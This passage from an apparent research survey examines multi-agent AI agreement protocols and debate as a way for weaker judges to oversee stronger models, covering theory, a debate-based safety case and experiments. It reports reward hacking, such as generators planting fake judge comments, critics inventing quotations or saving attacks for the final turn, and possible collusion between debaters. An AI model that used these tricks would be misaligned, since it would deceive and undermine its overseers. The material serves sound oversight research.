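The last column supposes that one clinic's agent will cheat if it benefits from cheating and that another may have been hijacked. Seven clinics need no further help. The secret-sharing example shows roughly why. Two bad agents must learn nothing from their two points, so the clinics need a curve that takes three points to determine. Correcting two false points takes four more, which makes seven. The clinics don't need to know what anyone stands to gain.

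Six clinics need to know each other's payoffs and to have a punishment strategy, which is a course of action that, if everyone else follows it, leaves the deviating players worse off than under the original plan, whatever they do. The clinics could agree that if anyone cheats, each buys alone at €10 a box instead of €8. Two cheating clinics need only 500 boxes between them, too few for the joint price, so they would lose €500 each. The punishment would also cost each honest clinic €500, and it fails against a clinic with a private offer at €7.

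Six clinics also cannot, in general, set a maximum number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove this with a game in which each player holds part of a secret, wants to learn the whole, and would rather the others did not. If everyone knows the last possible round, at some point a player can learn the secret and go silent, leaving another to guess, and it is then too late to punish. A known last round in the prisoner's dilemma causes a similar problem. Letting chance decide how long the exchange lasts avoids this and keeps the expected length finite, but a designer who gives agents a hard limit on messages could undo the guarantee.

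Five clinics can come arbitrarily close to replacing the trusted third party if they have either cryptography or a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. Without either, five are not enough, even with a punishment strategy. The proof treats the self-interested player as a traitor who is afraid of being caught and the other player as an ordinary traitor.

Three or four clinics also need a public-key infrastructure, a trusted way to establish which cryptographic key belongs to whom. With three clinics, no punishment strategy can exist, and the expected length of the exchange grows as the designer tries to reduce the possible gain from cheating.

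These limits are worst cases. Below each threshold, there is at least one game in which talk cannot replace the mediator, but a smaller group may still be able to replace it in a particular purchase.

The number of players needed also depends on how the possible cheats are divided between *k* and *t*. Two possible cheats with known payoffs count towards *k* and require five players if a punishment strategy exists. If nobody knows what the two want, they count towards *t* and the group needs seven players. Tomašev and colleagues expect a shift towards clients with unknown aims, which would move agents from *k* to *t* and so increase the number of players needed.

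Asynchronous communication requires even more players. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that more than 4*k* + 4*t* players can replace a mediator exactly, which means nine in the example, and Geffner and Halpern prove that fewer are not enough in general. With a punishment strategy, eight can be enough if each player leaves a kind of will. The will contains instructions for an executor to carry out if the discussion stalls, but an executor who can be relied on to do that is another trusted party.

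### Where the trust goes

Abraham and colleagues concede that their results move trust instead of removing it. The results all assume private channels that nobody can intercept. With few players, they write, "we have essentially shifted from trusting the mediator to trusting the PKI" (public-key infrastructure), and three companies could hire an auditing firm as a mediator. They argue that the theorems are useful for groups on the internet, which form and change too quickly to find a mediator they all trust and may find a key registry easier to accept.

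That trade is reasonable for many purposes, since a registry does not have to see the clinics' figures or choose their supplier. But the registry must also ensure that separate keys belong to separate participants. If one supplier can register five agents under different names, a group of seven may contain five bad members when the clinics planned for two. A valid key also does not show whether someone has hijacked the agent that uses it.

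### Participants that can be talked round

Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes the algorithm correctly. A computer program that relays messages and counts votes can do this, but a language model that reads the protocol as instructions may deviate from it by mistake.

Ruan and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers after seeing their peers' answers. On 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 answers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed one. The changes raised Llama's accuracy from 43% to 79%. However, no agent in this test was trying to mislead the others, and a persuasive liar could exploit the same willingness to change. The protocol that Ruan and colleagues built on these results allows for agents that stop responding but not for agents that lie, and it assumes that a model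 shown several solutions can match the best of them.

Persuasion also undermines a reassuring argument in the original work. Lamport and colleagues reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice can be called bad. The argument works if each general observes the enemy and reports his own view. If agents read each other's arguments before voting, a traitor can help create the split. And when a question has a correct answer, an even split among honest agents does not make the wrong answer acceptable.

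The line between honest and Byzantine participants is less clear too. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that follow the protocol but answer wrongly from agents that attack it, but counts both as Byzantine because a receiver cannot tell them apart. In one of its experiments, one attacker and two weaker models counted as three Byzantine agents out of seven. Under the classical bound, seven participants can withstand only two. The paper's results do not contradict the bound because it aims for a different guarantee, that good agents keep their ability to answer well. But a designer who counts every unreliable model as Byzantine will quickly have too few honest participants to satisfy the classical bound.

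The other difficult assumption is a fixed limit on the number of bad agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this number can grow while a system runs, as a harmful message spreads from agent to agent. The survey goes too far in concluding that the classical guarantees therefore do not apply. As Halpern describes, the theory already allows for an adversary that corrupts agents during the exchange, and the guarantees hold as long as the total stays within the limit. The harder problem is to justify any limit at all. Agents built on the same model are likely to fall for the same message, so the number of bad ones could jump from none to all, and adding more copies would then give little protection.

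Part of the solution is to run the protocol in ordinary software instead of the model. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that prompted models can fail to agree even when the group satisfies the 3*f* + 1 bound, but that filters from the classical theory restored agreement. This suggests that the theory was sound and that the models failed because of how they updated their proposals. Software can relay messages, check signatures and count votes exactly as the proofs require, so that each model contributes only its own choice of supplier.

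The proofs do not protect that choice. A designer can partly protect it by making each agent commit to an answer before it reads the other agents' arguments. A liar then cannot change the vote by persuasion, but a weak model also cannot learn from better ones, which is how Llama gained 36 percentage points.

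## The theory of debate before a weaker judge

A persuasive liar can swing a vote among agents because no agent is assigned to expose the lie. Judged debate assigns that task to an opponent, which is rewarded for doing it well, and leaves the verdict to a judge weaker than the debaters.

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters answer a question and argue in turn until the judge picks a winner. They choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A single exposed flaw is enough for a debater to lose, even if their other points stand.

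That last rule keeps debates short. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early would have missed the passport problem or the express service. Neither debater lists every advantage of both places, because each raises only the point it expects the other to be unable to answer. If the first debater now switches to Hawaii, it concedes that Alaska was wrong and loses.

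The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a claim to test, but in some cases it is easy to see why it would be true.

### Ten turns for 1,024 numbers

Suppose a clinic manager wants to know how many boxes of gloves Alder has delivered, according to 1,024 delivery notes, but has no time to add them up. One debater, the claimant, says 250,100. The other, the critic, correctly says 250,000.

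The claimant has to split its total into a figure for the first 512 notes and a figure for the rest. The manager checks that the two figures add up to 250,100. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false too, and the critic identifies a false one. The claimant then splits that figure in the same way.

| Turn | Notes in dispute | Claimant's figures for the two halves | True figures | Half the critic disputes |
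|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 124,000 and 126,100 | 124,000 and 126,000 | Second |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 62,900 and 63,200 | 62,900 and 63,100 | Second |
| 3 | 769 to 1,024 | 31,700 and 31,500 | 31,600 and 31,500 | First |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 801 and 802 | 240 and 350 | 240 and 250 | Second |

After ten turns, the dispute is about one delivery note. The manager opens note 802, reads "250 boxes", and declares the critic the winner. In total, the manager has done ten additions and read one note. If the claimant had told the truth, every figure would have been correct, and the critic would have lost no matter which halves it chose.

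Doubling the list's length adds only one turn, so a list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, too long for anyone to write down, would take 100 turns. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below a huge limit, and the judge tests only one number, at the end.

### What optimal play assumes

Complexity theory classifies questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them, so it gives a measure of what a weaker judge can decide. A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can solve within that limit. If an agent can show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. If a second agent can object, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a plan to which no objection succeeds?", and each further statement adds another layer to these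 questions.

Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

"Optimal play" means that a debater with a winning move always finds it, however much computation that takes. In the glove example, the critic had to know at every turn which half was false, so it had to add up the notes itself. That is easy for 1,024 notes but infeasible for 2¹⁰⁰. If only one of the 1,024 notes was false, a critic that guessed at every turn would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

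The theorem also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never errs, and it doesn't show that training would produce optimal debaters. For these reasons, Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also cautions against concluding that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

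*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very few bits when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a claimant writes out a calculation of 1,024 elementary logical operations and the critic names one as wrong. The judge reads ten bits to learn which operation it is, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs, 13 in all. For every question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, though the debaters' own work can still be enormous.

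### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

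Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves it is not prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest claimant says the number is prime because it has no factor below some point and none above it. The critic knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If it could pick the false one each time the range was split, the debate would lead it to a factor.

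Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the critic could explain that failing to find a factor proves little. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, a liar picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many such steps, the liar's argument probably contains several false premises, but the opponent can't say which ones they are.

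The judge sees nearly the same thing whether the claimant is honest or not. In both cases, the claimant presents a long argument and says it is very likely free of errors, and the critic says it probably contains one. The steps the judge checks are always correct if the claimant is honest and almost always correct if the claimant is dishonest. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't solve this by distrusting all such arguments, because the honest answers to the physics questions also needed long arguments that a few errors could ruin.

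Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it contains many flaws. Later protocols have tried to make each kind of argument work.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the claimant to write out its whole argument in steps that a careful person could check one by one. The critic reads all of it and names a step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can predict human judgement, so the critic will recognise any false step when it reads it.

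Doubly-efficient debate gets its name because, for an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater's work grows only roughly in proportion to *T*, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocol relies on cross-examination. Participants can question a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate, so a liar can't adapt its story as it goes.

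People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, a debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the critic objects, the judge asks a number of people. The debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

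This version requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most *K* times that amount. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*. In the worst case, *K* is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves the judge no work. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol needs millions of human judgements on the disputed step, so a practical version would need much smaller constants.

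The guarantee also requires the debaters to predict human judgement accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the steps. The most demanding condition is that the complete argument must exist in writing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own computation can be short even when the version that people can check is too long for the system to produce. For a large change to a program, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

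### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring a single path through a long argument, but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The critic, now called the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the claimant, now called the prover, has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

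1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the second and third steps on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

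At each stage, the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim above them. If this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover named the wrong direction, the prover loses. In the final stage, a human judgement replaces the implied probability. The prover also gains a small amount at the start, depending on how far the estimator agrees with its answer.

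A dishonest prover might claim that RSA-2048 is prime because there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The estimator replies that exactly one of these statements is false and gives each a 50% chance of being true. The prover can gain only by saying which estimate is too high. It doesn't know either, so on average it earns nothing, even though the same ignorance protected it in the original game.

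The paper proves that an honest prover earns at least a certain average payoff against any estimator. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can hold its average payoff below that level, and the shortfall grows the more often the prover answers wrongly. Training that reaches an equilibrium should therefore produce a prover that is right on all but a small fraction of questions. These guarantees apply only to averages, so a particular verdict can still be wrong.

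The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it uses. The honest estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, but the bound on its work contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per stage. With two subclaims the factor is 64, and with ten it is about a billion. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

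The honest prover's argument must also be stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and 2/3 of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof of 1,000 steps that fails if any step fails, ρ is 1,000. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

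The protocol gives the judge no way to tell a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so both lose. This is a safe way to fail, but it could make the method useless for questions whose only good arguments are unstable.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained stronger guarantees for the same class of questions with simpler rules. The critic either wins at once by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its subclaims, or picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters. If a claimant says that 2/3 of the papers on a subject support its view when at most half do, a random pick from the supposed supporters has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a false one. A claimant that relies on 50 papers out of 99 loses immediately, because a single mistake would reverse the majority.

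With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, a single debate catches a liar with a probability of at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The judge therefore needs several thousand debates, whereas checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99⁵ checks, or nearly ten billion. Each debater's best strategy is to answer every question honestly, whatever the other does. The critic needs to understand only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are true.

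Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it. New debate rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of fragile arguments. For mathematical claims, debaters could instead supply proofs that a program checks, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### A safety case and its missing premises

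A proof about a game is only part of an argument that a real system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else the argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and delivers a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

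The argument has four parts. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. That share stays small during deployment because the company keeps running debates on the agent's work and retraining it. The agent can't do serious harm with so few errors. For example, if 1% of its 500 actions in a session could be bad, it could take about five bad actions, so this last part holds only if sabotage requires many more.

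| Premise | What goes wrong without it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training explores all the good strategies | A debater avoids a winning argument on purpose, so training never rewards it | Buhl and colleagues had ideas but no reliable method |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | The debaters learn to build them | Proofs exist, for stable arguments only |
| Most relevant questions have stable arguments | The system is safe but gives few useful answers | Unknown |
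| Human judgements have little systematic error | The debaters learn to exploit shared biases | Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts |
| A few errors do little damage | One well-chosen error causes a disaster | Plausible for isolated, regularly reset systems |

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The protocol they were counting on has since appeared, but it still requires a stability condition, which Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests will be hard to remove. Some knowledge may also have no step-by-step argument behind it. For example, an experienced researcher may be right that an experiment is worth running but be unable to defend this in a debate.

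### What keeps the debaters opposed

The judge fully keeps only one of a supervisor's four jobs, deciding disputes. It checks one small claim at the end and leaves the search for errors to the critic. The rules assign the roles, and a training reward that favors honesty replaces enforcement.

The judge may also be absent once training is over. In the original proposal, trained agents can state their answers without a debate. In doubly-efficient debate, users trust the claimant's answer unless the critic objects, and no human judge is involved. The safety case continues debates during use, but a model that imitates human judges decides most of them. All these arrangements work only if the critic tries to win.

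Zero-sum reward is meant to ensure this. Debaters have no joint gain to protect, unlike partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who can both gain by cooperating. If two debaters agree to let each other's lies pass and take turns winning, neither does better on average than in honest debate, and whichever is due to lose can win at once by exposing the other's lie. This is true even when the game is repeated. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the debaters could then agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

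The reasoning fails if the debaters care about anything besides the score. Irving and colleagues describe a debater that hacks the system so that both sides win forever, which makes the game no longer zero-sum. A debater may also give up reward by withholding good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to learn, and its opponent may have the same motive, since the same model usually plays both sides. Buhl and colleagues add that copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, and that the model imitating the human judge could collude with the system it is judging. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest, rule-following debaters can still use what they choose to put in the transcript to pursue a hidden objective or disclose information they should not.

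One way to avoid collusion between debaters is to use a single agent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols in which the agent proves its result to a much weaker checker, even when the computation uses an outside source such as human judgement.

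## Experiments on debate before a weaker judge

The theory of debate assumes that the debaters argue as well as possible and that the judge rules correctly on small claims. To test real debaters and judges, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge can't reliably work out alone. Some researchers hide information from the judge, for example by letting only the debaters read a story. Others show the judge everything but use a weaker model, or a person who doesn't know the subject, as the judge. The second design is closer to the problem debate is supposed to solve, because a person supervising a very capable AI system may have every document and still be unable to follow the work.

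### The choice of baseline

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In the original version, researchers assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

This choice can reverse a result. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right 50% of the time if the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant chooses its own answers and gets 74% of them right, the same judge is right 74% of the time. A debate that led to 70% accuracy would be more accurate than the first kind of consultancy and less accurate than the second.

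| Baseline | What the judge gets | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question only | The debaters add something to the judge's own ability |
| Assigned consultancy | One AI arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time | An opponent protects the judge from a misleading adviser |
| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for its own answer | A critic catches mistakes that the adviser did not intend |
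| Double consultancy | Two AIs arguing separately | Hearing the two sides respond to each other is better than two separate opinions |

Most of the early evidence for debate came from comparing it with assigned consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this evidence as showing that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

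### Early results with hidden and visible evidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced the consultancy baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters. The team hired half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research. The debaters argued about stories that the judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many errors in the consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

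In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate the same kind of question. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, which suggested that persuasion helped the true side more than the false one.

When only the debaters can read the story, a debater can help the judge by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering directly, across a wider range of tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate still did better than assigned consultancy, but it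 did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate succeeds in some experiments and fails in others. In their setup, a proposer solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic chooses whether to agree with the solution. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, so nobody has to defend an answer they think is false.

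They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If a proposer is right 60% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never catches a wrong one. In the table, one point is 0.01. The last column gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

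| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge's own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | No clear effect | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | No clear effect | 67%, 53% |

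In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. The team describes this as a capability threshold that a judge must pass before debate is useful. Five pairings are too few to show whether checking matters separately from general ability.

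Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and that message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. One independent critique may therefore be enough for labelling answers, and it takes much less compute than a long debate.

One objection was that these exchanges are not really debates. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win, so the set-up resembles a grader with added steps and doesn't test what happens when one side tries to deceive the judge. The team accepted this, but replied that their design gives the fairest comparison with open consultancy and that they plan to train debaters under both competitive and partly cooperative rewards. A second objection was that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it penalises judges who agree too often, as they do in consultancy. The team answered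 that ordinary accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

Their later results on mathematics show how much the baseline matters. With the gpt-oss models, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with no arguments for it. The consultant's arguments had lowered the judge's score, and adding a critic only brought it back to roughly where it was without them.

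The judges may also depend on the critic more than the table suggests. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this drop, since those are the ones critics get wrong. Even so, a judge that follows a good critic this closely would have little protection against a dishonest one.

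### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that debate is more useful to people than to models. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and the judges could see everything the debaters said. Each judge chose a statement before and after a single session. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

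The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The two groups started ten points apart, so the nine-point difference between their final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit than the 16-point gain. The 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise they measured there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

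Groups of people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted. Adding more judges did not help when the judges were models. Single model judges gave mixed results too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left fewer errors to fix and made it more likely that a debate would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

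Human judges have biases that a debater could learn to exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side used a cognitive bias, such as the pull of a longer argument. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the debate, 119 sided with that debater. Only two of the eight who did sided with it, but eight people are too few to support much of a conclusion. Judges who alluded to the bias chose that debater about as often as the rest, so noticing the bias was not enough by itself to protect them from it.

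Letting a judge check a few facts can also make its decisions worse. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries, with one copy arguing for the wrong answer. The judge, a third copy, could not see the text that described the countries. It chose the wrong side in 1.9% of 318 debates when it could check nothing, and in 9.4% when it could ask two questions of a fact-checking model that had the text. It made no mistakes when it could ask twenty questions, but that condition covered only 39 debates. Two questions also raised a much smaller judge's error rate, from 18.6% to 26.1%.

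The larger judge mostly went wrong because the fact-checker rejected something that was true or nearly true. In one case the judge asked whether a state had paid a fine without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no". The smaller judge usually went wrong by asking about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, getting a "yes", and then trusting the rest of that side's argument. In the theoretical protocols, the debaters narrow their dispute to one step before the judge checks anything. Here the judge had to decide which of many statements mattered, which a weak judge is likely to do badly.

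### Training debaters to win

Most of these debaters were ordinary models following a prompt. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training gives a debater many chances to learn what fools the judge. In an encouraging early result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against copies of themselves.

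Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a more capable model on harder questions. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model according to a judge model's verdicts. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to get good verdicts for bad answers. In the debate game, a generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The same model plays both generator and critic, and the judge never changes.

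Without a critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages written to look like comments from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over training without a critic, because on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

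The critic learned to mislead the judge as well. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers kept the game balanced by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will end in judge hacking unless designers restrict the players in a similar way.

With a weaker judge, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may have seemed useless to Elasky and colleagues because their critics, which had not been trained to win, raised honest objections that needed no reply.

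Who speaks last also matters. In work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that their generator became more accurate even as its critic deceived the judge with spurious objections. In one version, the critic learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues,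 however, found in preliminary tests that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the generator.

The two results may be compatible. Arcadia's proposer could only choose among answers a model had already written, for 28 questions in the main experiment. A generator in training has many more steps to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. If that explanation is right, an untrained critic would be good enough to screen finished answers but too weak to supply a training reward.

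Prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, performed poorly in its first training experiment. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions. A much stronger model stood in for the human judge and ruled on the last subclaim. The agents either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into play that conveyed no information.

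The second outcome is the babbling equilibrium of cheap-talk theory. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that competition between debaters does not rule it out, so a zero-sum reward alone can't guarantee that a judge learns anything. Other equilibria can be informative, and the problem is getting training to reach one.

Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find the honest play that the theorems describe, and they argue that the small size of their models does not fully explain the failure. Their experiment can't settle whether it does, because a model this small may be unable to split a question into useful subclaims. Training also lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, so the prover had no more than 20 updates. In addition, the theory allows the honest estimator more computing power than the prover,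 but here both started as the same model. The result is a reason to doubt that the protocol is easy to train, but it is weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

### Looking for the disagreement together

If training to win teaches debaters to mislead, designers could ask them to cooperate instead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 cases in which two models gave different answers to an expert-level question and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave its verdict.

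| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the first answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Since exactly one of the two models was right, choosing between their answers at random would be correct 50% of the time. The debates therefore did not help these judges choose between the answers. Disagreement resolution did clearly better, but it did not do better than always trusting the stronger model, although a judge would need some way to know which model that was.

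The average also combines very different results from the two pairs of models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, double consultancy beat both. In another test of that pair, stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with disagreement resolution, perhaps because they could follow the conflict well enough to learn from it.

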